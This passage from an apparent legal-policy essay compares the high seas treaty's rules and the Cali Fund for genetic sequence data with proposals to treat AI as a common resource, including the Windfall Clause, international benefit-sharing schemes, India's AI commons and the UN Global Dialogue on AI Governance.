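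The definition in Article 133 strongly supports the American reading of the Convention, but it does not show that the same rule would be fair in a new treaty. Letting anyone collect microbes harms almost nobody, because plenty remain. It is harder to decide whether a company that starts with a microbe from outside every country's territory should be able to patent what it makes and owe nothing. A rule that covered only the seabed would also have been awkward, since a microbe's status would have depended on whether the submarine picked it up from the rock or from the water just above.

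The phrase "common heritage" nearly disappeared from the talks. Goonesekere found that a draft of 17 May 2019 no longer contained it. At the next session, the Group of 77, China and several other states asked for it to be restored. Algeria, speaking for the African Group, said that leaving it out would be like "giving life to a treaty of this importance without a soul". The United States wanted to keep the phrase out of the rules on genetic resources.

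Both sides got their wording into Article 7, which lists the principles that guide the parties. These include the common heritage of humankind "which is set out in the Convention" and the freedom of marine scientific research, "together with other freedoms of the high seas". Supporters of common heritage can argue that it now guides the whole treaty, while opponents can reply that the principle as set out in the Convention covers only minerals.

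It is hard to accept Goonesekere's view that the treaty is strong evidence that common heritage has become customary law beyond national jurisdiction. The treaty names common heritage alongside a rival principle, which makes it weak evidence for either, and Russia dissociated itself from the consensus when the conference adopted it. Rometius and Wang argue more convincingly that common heritage remains abstract and gives governments little practical guidance.

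Article 11 is more specific and contains several elements of common heritage, including the ban on sovereignty claims, peaceful use and benefit for all humanity. It leaves out joint control over access. The university must give notice of its cruise, but the treaty doesn't require it to get anyone's permission.

### What the university and the company would have to do

The university's government must ensure that the treaty's online platform, the Clearing-House Mechanism, receives a notice six months before the cruise, or as early as possible. The notice covers where the ship is going, what the researchers hope to collect, how they will manage the data, and how scientists from developing countries could take part. The platform then automatically issues a batch identifier, a code that should stay with the samples and the sequences.

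A second notice, due within a year of collection, must give the exact location of the find and the location of the samples and data. The parties must ensure that samples and sequences are available in public repositories within three years of the start of research and development. Repositories report every two years on how often people have obtained material that carries a batch identifier. If the detergent company patents its enzyme, its government must ensure that the platform also receives details of the patent, the product and, once available, sales.

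*The Novel Notification Information System for Marine Genetic Resources*, a legal analysis of these rules, calls them a "light touch" system and finds many open questions about how they will work. National laws will also differ. Britain requires seven months' notice instead of six, according to *BBNJ Implementation on MGR and DSI* (2026), a guide from CETAF, a network of European natural history collections.

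The weakest point is the batch identifier. It can stay with a frozen sample that moves between laboratories, but a company that downloads a sequence can easily keep it without the identifier. The identifier is even less useful when a product draws on many sequences. If a company designs an enzyme with software trained on millions of genes, each gene may have contributed a little, and nobody could tell how much those from the Atlantic vent contributed.

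Rometius and Wang also point to a gap for derivatives, such as a cancer drug extracted from a sponge. A derivative contains no genes, so it falls outside the definition of a marine genetic resource, although research on an organism's biochemistry still counts as use. Caribbean states had asked to include derivatives. Rometius and Wang propose including them by interpretation, with a list of exceptions so that companies know what is exempt.

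The rules also apply to samples and data from before the treaty took effect, unless a government opts out when it joins. Belgium opted out, according to the UN Treaty Collection. If the countries with the largest biotechnology industries did the same, much of the samples and data that companies use today would be exempt.

### What other countries would receive

The treaty's most immediate benefits are non-financial and include access to samples and data, places on research cruises, training and marine technology. These can start before anyone has sold a product. But Rometius and Wang note that governments have unevenly enforced similar promises in earlier treaties.

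The first money will come from governments. Each year, every developed country that has joined the treaty must pay into a special fund half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget. If the budget were $10 million and Germany's share were $1 million, Germany would pay another $500,000 into the fund. Even if developed countries covered the whole budget, the fund would receive only $5 million. But these payments don't require anyone to trace a sequence, and they give developing countries something even if no company has sold a product yet.

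These payments continue until the parties adopt permanent rules, which they can do by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus. The treaty suggests three possible methods:

- payments when a product reaches certain stages of development;
- a percentage of product sales;
- a periodic fee that depends on each country's overall level of activity.

A country can delay the new rules for itself by up to four years. Goonesekere expects the treaty to make companies pay for these resources for the first time, but whether it does will depend on which method the parties choose. Leaving the terms until later is close to what Pardo wanted for nodules.

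The treaty received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025 (High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*) and entered into force on 17 January 2026. Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries brought the number of parties to 100 that September (High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026)), and Nigeria deposited its ratification two months later (allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026)). The United States has not joined.

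A preparatory commission has met three times, but the parties will not hold their first conference until January 2027, so they have not yet decided anything about permanent payments. The conference will give priority to institutions and procedure. According to the UN's register (2026), Ireland submitted the first notice of a cruise on 16 July 2026. The notice received an interim reference number, presumably because the permanent platform was not ready.

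### The Cali Fund

Governments have tried another way to charge for genetic data. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each country controls the genetic resources in its own territory. Brazil can require a company that wants one of its plants to negotiate terms, but the company could often avoid this by downloading the plant's genetic sequence. In 2024 almost every country agreed to create the Cali Fund to close that loophole, as Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation* explains. The fund opened in February 2025.

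Large companies in sectors that rely on genetic data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, agribusiness and technology, are asked to pay 1 per cent of their profit or 0.1 per cent of their revenue into the Cali Fund. The payment does not depend on which sequence led to which product. A company counts as large if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, which Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund, one year on* gives as $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average annual profit over three years. Half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

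The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. If companies may choose between them, a drug company with a 25 per cent margin would pay less on revenue, while a supermarket supplier with a 3 per cent margin would pay less on profit. A company that made a loss could pay nothing.

*Could corporates end up paying USD 2bn for genetic data?*, by the financial think tank Planet Tracker, raised the possibility of companies paying $2 billion into the Cali Fund. At the fund's rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue, companies with combined revenue of $2 trillion would have to take part. The first payment was $1,000, from a British start-up (Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*). At the same rate, this would match revenue of $1 million, so the start-up was probably too small to be expected to pay. By October 2026 the fund had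 received $7,085 from three companies, according to an Agence France-Presse figure reported in EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026).

The simplest explanation is that payment is voluntary. A company that pays gets the same data as a competitor that doesn't. Paying may not give a company much legal protection either. Countries keep their own rules on access to genetic resources, so a company could pay the fund and still face a claim from Brazil.

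Governments discussed these problems at the biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the existing rates and proposes a working group to develop the system further. It also supports annual certificates for companies that pay, but leaves their legal effect for later work. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries agreed on all the major texts and will next meet in 2028.

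The draft also includes an interim formula for distributing money, which would apply only if the fund reached $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected. Of the half for governments, 20 per cent would be divided equally among eligible countries, 10 per cent would be weighted towards those with lower incomes, and 70 per cent would be allocated according to an index of biodiversity.

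The formula would matter a good deal if the money arrived. Makowska and Curran (2026) calculated that a formula based mainly on where genetic data came from would send nearly half the money to wealthy countries with large research sectors, and 6.4 per cent to African states. The high seas treaty avoids this problem because high-seas organisms come from no country. Its parties will instead have to weigh population, income and need, as the Seabed Authority's Finance Committee has been doing for years.

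### Payment by sector against payment by use

Three hypothetical companies each have annual revenue of $10 billion and profit of $800 million. Under payment by use, a company owes 2 per cent of its sales of any product traceable to a high-seas organism. Under payment by sector, it owes the Cali Fund's rate of 1 per cent of profit.

| What the company does | Payment by use | Payment by sector |
|---|---|---|
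| Sells $40 million of an enzyme traced to a vent microbe | $800,000 | $8 million |
| Compares thousands of sequences to design an enzyme with no single source | Nothing | $8 million |
| Uses no sequence data | Nothing | Nothing, if it can show this |

Payment by use seems fairer to the first company, since it pays in proportion to what it earned from the ocean. But it rewards the second company for using so much data that nobody can trace its sources, and it gives every company a reason to lose track of them. Patent offices could help by asking applicants where their material came from. A 2024 treaty negotiated at the World Intellectual Property Organization would require this for genetic resources, but it does not mention sequence data.

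Experience with crops also suggests that payments based on use are slow to arrive. Under a plant treaty in force since 2004, seed companies that take samples from shared collections sign a contract, and must pay 0.77 per cent of sales if they stop others from using the resulting product for breeding. The first sizeable payment, about $119,000, arrived in 2018. The delay may partly reflect the many years that plant breeding takes. Payments for sequence data may be harder to collect, because people who download a sequence do not sign for a physical sample as these companies did.

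Payment by sector is easier to administer because companies already report revenue and profit. But it resembles a tax, and a company that uses a database twice a year may pay as much as one that depends on it. The Yerevan draft notes this concern and calls for a study of payments linked to particular products and services. Such payments might be fairer, but they would require some of the tracing that the fund was meant to avoid.

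The Cali Fund's $7,085 is stronger evidence against voluntary payment than against payment by sector. Since 2012, makers of influenza vaccines and related products have shared an annual bill set at half the running costs of the World Health Organization's influenza laboratory network, about $28 million. Nobody has to trace sales to particular virus samples. The companies have a strong reason to pay, because the network supplies the viruses they need for each season's vaccine. Companies have no such reason to pay for the public sequence databases, and closing these to non-payers would also hurt researchers in poor countries.

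The high seas treaty could apply the sector approach with more force than the Cali Fund, because its parties may adopt a fee based on each country's overall activity. Governments would owe the fee and could recover it from their own companies. This looks more workable than a royalty on each product, and the notices and batch identifiers would still be useful to scientists. But American companies would be outside the system unless the United States joined, and a company that had paid the Cali Fund on its whole profit could reasonably object to paying again for the high seas data in the same database.

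## Can AI built by private companies count as a common resource?

A company that makes an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe starts with something nobody made, whereas an AI company builds its own model with chips and staff it pays for. Anyone who wants to treat AI as common heritage must therefore explain why the rest of the world has a claim on something a company made and owns.

The argument has four steps:

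1. AI rests on knowledge and data that humanity produced.
2. Those who build on a common stock owe something in return.
3. They owe it to everyone.
4. An international regime should make sure they pay.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend the first three steps. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s a family of London barber-surgeons, the Chamberlens, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. In 1959 a Volvo engineer designed the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning through goods, services or money. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his employer would owe something if he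 is right.

They give five arguments. The one closest to the common heritage principle concerns the "global tree of knowledge", their name for the ideas, data and methods people have accumulated over millennia, and for the schools, laboratories and public services that help produce more.

### Whose knowledge and data AI uses

The claim about knowledge is hard to dispute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace modern computing back to the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and no company could have worked out all the mathematics and physics that computing relies on.

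Training data are harder to treat as a common resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes them as drawn from the writing and images of much of humanity. But unlike the nodules on the seabed, which nobody owned, much of what AI companies have copied belongs to novelists, photographers and newspapers. Garrido-Merchán notes that openly licensed data are becoming scarcer as rights-holders restrict their use for training. A novelist may reasonably want an AI company to pay her for using her book, and calling the book mankind's heritage would weaken her claim. The first step of the argument therefore works well for published science and old texts, but much less well for recent books and personal photographs.

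### Whether using common knowledge creates a debt

The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people owe something merely because others have benefited them. In his 1974 example, neighbours set up a loudspeaker and take turns running it for a day. Someone who has enjoyed listening from a window does not have to give up a day when their turn comes. On this view, an engineer who learned calculus at school owes the rest of humanity nothing for it.

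Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the listeners in Nozick's example, are not passive, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. They add that Nozick was asking whether others could force someone to contribute, so a company might still have a moral duty to contribute that nobody may enforce. This second reply does not support a treaty, however, because a treaty would force companies to pay.

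Another difficulty is that the argument applies to far more than AI. People who make bicycles and films also rely on inherited knowledge, and governments rarely ask them for anything beyond taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value. This limit is sensible, but it depends on how much good a technology can do, rather than how much it relies on inherited knowledge. AI companies do not obviously rely on Leibniz's work more than calculator companies do.

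Companies can also say that they have already paid through taxes and wages. *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, an editorial about similar claims on gene research, rejects this argument because everyone has a civic duty to pay tax. The stronger reply is that an American company's taxes may repay the American public for the research it funded, but very little of that money reaches people in countries like Chad.

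### Whether companies owe it to everyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask whether fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands contribute to AI. One possible answer is that everyone owns the Earth's natural resources in common, an idea they trace to Thomas Paine, so a company that uses minerals in its chips owes everyone a return. This conflicts with international law, which gives each country control of the minerals in its own territory, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would probably object to a claim that its cobalt belongs to mankind.

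Their other answer is that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so sharing with everyone is the best way to avoid leaving out someone who contributed. This is a fair reason for giving everyone something, but it does not support the special regard for developing countries that common heritage requires. If people are owed a share because they contributed, those who contributed most should receive most, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more. Much of the research and online text behind AI came from rich countries, so payments based on contribution could favour them, as Makowska and Curran found for genetic data.

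Poor countries have a better claim on other grounds that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Arguments from luck and need give a clearer reason to favour poor countries, but they apply to anyone rich enough to help, not only to those who build AI. Arguments from human rights lose their force once people's basic needs are met.

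### Whether an international regime should secure the return

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to benefit from a technology from a right to decide how it is governed, although they think people probably have both. They do not propose a regime, and they leave open whether people should benefit through free services, ordinary markets, government programmes or redistributed profits. They reject only a company's claim to keep all the benefit for itself. Someone could accept their whole case and still oppose joint management and a ban on private ownership, two central elements of common heritage.

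Lawyers disagree about whether sharing the benefits of AI calls for an international regime. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, criticises debates about AI for neglecting who gains, who loses and who decides. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog calls for a dedicated institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to propose one formally. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is sceptical, partly because international law traditionally deals with the obligations of states and its categories do not fit the economics of AI.

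The seabed regime offers a partial answer to Figueroa's argument, because it regulates companies through the states that sponsor them. But a mining company needs the Seabed Authority to grant it exclusive rights to a site, while an AI company gets its property rights from national law and needs nothing comparable from an international body. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a regime without those two governments would have few companies to charge.

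### Two proposals to make AI itself common

Other writers want to change the legal status of AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Khong and Mon, 2023) proposes freeing basic AI components from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment with them. It describes AI as a combination of datasets, algorithms and the models they produce.

This could stop a company from using a patent to block a basic technique, but it would not make the company publish its model. A company can keep a model secret without a patent, as the Chamberlen family did with its obstetric forceps. It also resembles *res communis* more than common heritage, because anyone could use the components without owing anything. Companies with the most computing power would probably gain the most.

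*Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle*, a 2018 conference paper by Tzimas, proposes treating increasingly autonomous AI systems as a global commons while they are more than things but not yet legal persons. Tzimas thinks they may eventually become legal persons. The commons would include whatever the systems create. He argues that a company should not own a discovery that did not result from its own programming, and that control of such powerful technology should not depend on the pursuit of profit. He concedes that the law of the global commons mainly concerns spaces and that AI is not a space.

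His point about discoveries is more persuasive, since a rule against patenting them would leave them free for all to use. But a system's unpredictability does not show that it has no owner, since a farmer owns a calf without having designed it. And if AI systems are close to being persons, it is odd to make them the joint property of mankind.

### How AI differs from nodules

The ban on owning the seabed took no existing property from anyone, but a ban on owning AI models would take them from the companies that paid for them and leave investors little reason to finance the next ones. The Law of the Sea Convention does let miners sell the minerals they recover, so a closer equivalent for AI would allow private ownership but attach conditions to sales.

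The deep seabed also lies beyond national jurisdiction, whereas a data centre in Texas is subject to American law. Antarctica is a better comparison in this respect, because the countries already in charge kept control when others asked for a share.

AI is also already in use, whereas the seabed negotiators argued over mines that did not exist. AI companies have customers and shareholders who can see what a new obligation would cost them. Many people already benefit from AI without a treaty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that markets have spread consumer AI quickly around the world, although two billion people still lack internet access.

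A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Once a company releases them, anyone can copy them without leaving less for others. Chips are more like seabed nodules, since two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. According to Garrido-Merchán, computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern because it is detectable and measurable, owners can deny access to it, and very few manufacturers supply the chips.

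Finally, sharing a model can spread dangerous abilities. A model that helps design vaccines might also help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that does not arise from giving Chad a tonne of nickel. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing knowledge that has harmful uses and suggest providing safer tools and services instead. People could then benefit without access to the technology itself, but the company would still control it.

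### Five things that could be common

"AI" can mean at least five different things that governments might share, and the elements of common heritage fit each of them differently:

| | Ban on ownership | Joint management | Sharing with all countries | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Possible for old texts and public records; conflicts with copyright and privacy elsewhere | Possible for a shared archive | Easy to copy, but of little use without chips | Hard to enforce after copying |
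| Research knowledge | Largely true of published ideas; not of patents and trade secrets | Hardly necessary once published | Easy, if countries have trained researchers | Hard to enforce after publication |
| Model weights | Possible if the developer gives up its rights | Realistic only before release | Through free copies or a shared service | Enforceable only while an operator controls access |
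| Computing power | Would require taking or buying chips | Possible for a shared facility | By dividing computing time | An operator can refuse users |
| Profits | Makes little sense, though a treaty could claim a share | Possible through a fund | Direct, once governments agree on a formula | Concerns the business, not the money |

None of the five easily meets every element. Published knowledge comes closest to having no owner, but nobody can control how people use it. Computing power and profits are much easier to manage and divide, but they plainly belong to someone.

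A computing facility that many governments bought together could probably meet the most elements of common heritage. It would be common because governments paid for it, much as the Enterprise would have been, not because AI had a special legal status. Countries would also have to use it together, because dividing 100,000 chips equally among 170 governments would give each fewer than 600, far too few to train a leading model.

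Sharing a company's profits avoids the danger of spreading model weights and the problem of tracing training data. But a claim to part of those profits is closer to a tax than to common ownership, and the company would still decide what to build.

### A model that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, a university in Kenya, for example, can adapt the model to Swahili without asking permission, and its copy leaves no less for anyone else. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, notes in the foreword to the university's report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that the UN's Global Digital Compact recognises open models as tools that can help societies pursue their own priorities. He rejects the assumption that what benefits the public in one country will do so everywhere.

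Releasing a model's weights doesn't make it common heritage, because the company alone decided how to train it and may keep its next model private. Garrido-Merchán similarly distinguishes open access, which lets anyone take a resource, from a governed commons, in which a defined community makes the rules. He also warns that open weights leave power concentrated when a few companies control the computing resources and nobody knows what data went into the model. The company also can't withdraw copies from someone who uses them to plan an attack.

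BLOOM, a 2022 language model, came somewhat closer to being a common resource. Researchers in the BigScience collaboration built it with publicly granted supercomputer time and released it under an open licence. But BigScience was a group of volunteers and institutions, and mankind had no more say in its decisions than in a company's.

### A data centre in orbit

If the main obstacle to treating AI as a common resource were that data centres are on national territory, moving one into space should remove it. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission conditionally approved part of SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital*, 2026). The first must be in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch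 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The plan would avoid physical and regulatory limits on the ground, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

These satellites would not become common heritage. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and launching it does not change who owns it, just as a ship on the high seas still belongs to its owner. The Moon Agreement would not make the satellites common heritage either, because it does not cover orbits around the Earth.

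The orbits that SpaceX's satellites would use are more like a common resource than the computers on board. SpaceX cannot own an orbit, but a million satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up could leave less room for other countries. Under the most demanding reading of the Outer Space Treaty that Deplano describes, poorer countries might also ask for computing time on the satellites.

### The human genome

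The human genome resembles AI more than the seabed does, because it has no single location and anyone can copy its sequence. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls it the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", though early drafts called it the common heritage of mankind. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) reports that developing countries feared this phrase would let international companies appropriate the genome, while developed countries disliked its communal aspect. In the seabed talks, developing countries had wanted the same phrase in order to keep companies from appropriating the seabed.

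Article 4 of UNESCO's declaration on the human genome says the genome "in its natural state" must not give rise to financial gains. Like "in place" in the Moon Agreement, this wording leaves room for companies to profit from what they make later, such as a drug. Article 12 says the benefits of genetic advances shall be available to all, but it requires no payments and creates no authority, and UNESCO acknowledges that the declaration is not binding. *The human genome as common heritage* (2007) argues that even a proper common heritage regime would have allowed patents on genes. The US Supreme Court did rule out patents on naturally occurring human DNA in 2013, but it based its decision on American patent law.

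Scientists did more than UNESCO to keep the human genome sequence public. In 1996 the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that its laboratories would publish their sequences online daily. Two years later the geneticist Craig Venter founded a private company, Celera Genomics, which planned to finish first and build proprietary databases. The public project sped up its work, and both groups announced rough drafts in June 2000. The public project's data were free for anyone to use, so no company could keep the sequence to itself.

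Governments might try the same approach with AI by paying for a public model and releasing it. But the genome changes very slowly, so one good sequence stays useful for decades, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months. A public project would have to keep spending as much as the largest companies and decide whether each new model was safe to release.

The declaration did not secure a share of profits either. The ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an association of geneticists, suggested in its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000) that companies give 1 to 3 per cent of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, noted that the organisation had no legal power to require this. *Genetic Benefit Sharing* names one Canadian company, Newfound Genomics, that gave 1 per cent.

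Kabata and Thaldar think common heritage suits the genome of the human species but not the genes of a particular person, who has rights to privacy and control over their own data. A treaty that declared people's messages and medical records part of a common pool of training data would raise the same problem. They instead recommend the human right to share in the benefits of science, which appears in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That right is compatible with a company owning its model, and the same article of the declaration protects authors' interests. A 1966 covenant makes the right binding on the countries that have joined it. China has joined, but the United States signed in 1977 and has never ratified it.

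## Proposals for sharing AI's gains, set against the seabed and space terms

The right to share in the benefits of science does not specify how much an AI company should pay, or to whom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Signing would be voluntary, so the scheme would not need a treaty.

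### Paying out of extreme profits

Under the clause, a company owes nothing until its yearly pre-tax profit reaches 0.1 per cent of world output. Above that, it pays at rates that rise in steps, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their rates only as an illustration.

World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $159 billion before tax for that year, its latest full-year result. An imaginary company that earned 2 per cent of world output would make $2.34 trillion. At the illustrative rates, the two would owe:

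| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Alphabet | Imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1–1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% | $0.42 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% | Nothing | $234 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $11.7 trillion | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | | $0.42 billion | $244.5 billion |

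Alphabet's payment would be about 5 cents per person worldwide. The imaginary company's payment would be nearly five times the inflation-adjusted sum Pardo expected the seabed to provide for poor countries each year.

No large AI company is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it, no technology company earned enough to owe anything. Signing would now cost Alphabet money, though the 1 per cent rate is only about what a typical large American company already gives to charity.

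The trigger is better designed than the seabed's production ceiling. It rises with the world economy, so nobody has to forecast demand decades ahead. It also counts all of a company's profit, so nobody has to work out how much of Alphabet's profit came from AI and how much from search advertising. The small early payments would let the bodies that hand out the money set up their procedures while little was at stake, and would help show a court that the company had meant to be bound.

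But the amount owed under the clause depends on the size of each company, not on total earnings from AI. One company with 9 per cent of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion. Ten companies with 0.9 per cent each would together owe about $94 billion, a twentieth as much.

Companies might sign the clause to please customers, attract researchers or reduce the risk of hostile regulation. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could lawfully sign partly because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs little. That argument weakens as profits grow. The lead author gave an OpenAI address for correspondence, and OpenAI helped fund the work. Their report compares the clause to OpenAI's own rule at the time, which capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. OpenAI dropped that cap when it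 reorganised in 2025, before it had made any profit.

Governments could take a share of AI profits without waiting for voluntary contributions. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) presents an economic model in which raising the public's share of AI profits from a low level to about a third could substitute for a substantial advance in AI's abilities. Full nationalisation added less. A government could collect its share through taxes, or by owning investments as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do. Both methods help countries that have AI companies or money to invest. Chad has little of either, and it cannot tax what Alphabet earns in California.

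### Resources, access or money

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to share the benefits of AI. A rich country that wanted to help Kenya could share resources, such as computing time, data and engineers. It could share access to AI through cheaper services, free model weights or applications for clinics and schools. Or it could share the proceeds by sending Kenya part of its companies' profits or its own tax revenue.

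The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the report, considers access relatively easy to arrange, provided someone guards against misuse. Sharing money gives the recipient the most choice, but it is hard to organise and may give Kenya no part in developing AI. Sharing resources could give Kenya a part, though it might slow research at the leading companies.

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties that apply to all three:

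- Markets may spread the benefits anyway.
- The governments and companies whose agreement is needed may have no reason to give it.
- Wider access may spread dangerous abilities, or intensify a race that makes AI less safe.
- Leading states may hold back for strategic reasons, as the United States does when it restricts exports of advanced chips.
- A powerful state may use its help to put pressure on the countries that receive it.

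*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training with measures to prevent misuse by stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It resembles the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than the seabed regime. That treaty promised countries that renounced the bomb access to peaceful nuclear technology.

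The proposal closest to the Enterprise is the "Frontier AI Collaborative" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). This international body would bring advanced AI to people whom private companies serve badly, and give experts a head start in studying new threats. It would probably share the Enterprise's problem, because the countries with the money and technology would be setting up a rival to their own companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is less ambitious. It proposes development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks, and "controlled" flows of computing power, data and algorithms. These institutions already have experience lending money, but the funds would still need contributors.

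### India's "global AI commons"

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Beforehand, Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) reported that the government would push for a "global AI commons", a shared collection of applications for education, health and farming that developing countries could adopt. Abhishek Singh, who runs India's AI mission, wanted to keep AI from becoming "private infrastructure controlled by a few companies". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, he also wanted a common funding facility and a "Trust Commons" for safeguards such as watermarks on AI-generated content.

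The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons* pointed out that the plan was more modest than its name. India proposed to share applications, but not chips or company profits. A clinic in Kenya might get a free program for reading X-rays and still have to pay an American company for the model it runs on.

The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), weakened the plan further. It "takes note" of a Global AI Impact Commons as a voluntary way to spread successful uses of AI, and recognises a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, but omits the funding facility. Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States could hold that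 position and still endorse the declaration because it was not binding. It had likewise readily accepted the words "common heritage" in 1970.

### The UN Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes American opposition at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch that September. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers among the delegates.

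The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had urged governments to produce a roadmap with annexes that they could negotiate and carry out. The Geneva meeting instead produced a summary by the two chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations broadly agreed, without committing any government to spend money, that AI has great promise along with risks, that gaps in computing power and skills call for sustained investment, that human rights need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

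The Group of 77 asked for much less on AI than it had at the seabed talks. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls for technology transfer, permanent support for training and institutions, and "innovative voluntary financing options". It does not call for a levy, a share of profits or an international body that would build AI. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) went somewhat further, backing a Global Fund on AI and asking governments to class training data as a "sovereign resource". The data proposal is nearly the opposite of common heritage, since each country would control its own data, as it controls its own plants and minerals.

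EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes access to AI as the one recurring theme that could lead to commitments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that governments ranked building capacity first in the Dialogue's consultations, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and, according to Brookings, has no mandate yet to meet after that.

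### The terms side by side

| | What triggers payment | Who pays | Who decides | Compulsory technology transfer | If the leading state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, 1982 terms | Applying for a contract, holding it, then mining | Miners; member states also finance the Enterprise | The Seabed Authority | Yes, at a commercial price | A quarter of the Enterprise's finance is missing |
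| Seabed, 1994 terms | Applying for a contract, then mining | Miners | The Authority, with vetoes for groups of states | No | Its companies may mine and pay the Authority nothing |
| Moon Agreement | Unsettled until the parties write a regime | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | The Agreement binds none of the main space powers |
| Windfall Clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Companies that sign | A body named in the contract | No | Its companies can still sign |
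| New Delhi Declaration | Nothing | Nobody has to | Each participant for itself | No | Little changes, since nothing is binding |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing | Voluntary donors | Nobody; governments only discuss | No | Talks continue without it |

The AI schemes avoid the fixed quantities that did so much damage in 1982, but mostly because all of them except the Windfall Clause contain no obligations. The clause has one advantage over the treaties, because a company in California could sign it even if the US government rejected every international agreement on AI. But developing countries would have a say in how the money was spent only if the contract gave them one. O'Keefe and colleagues want the body that distributes the money to be both politically legitimate and acceptable to the AI companies, and those aims could easily conflict.

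### Whether markets will spread the gains anyway
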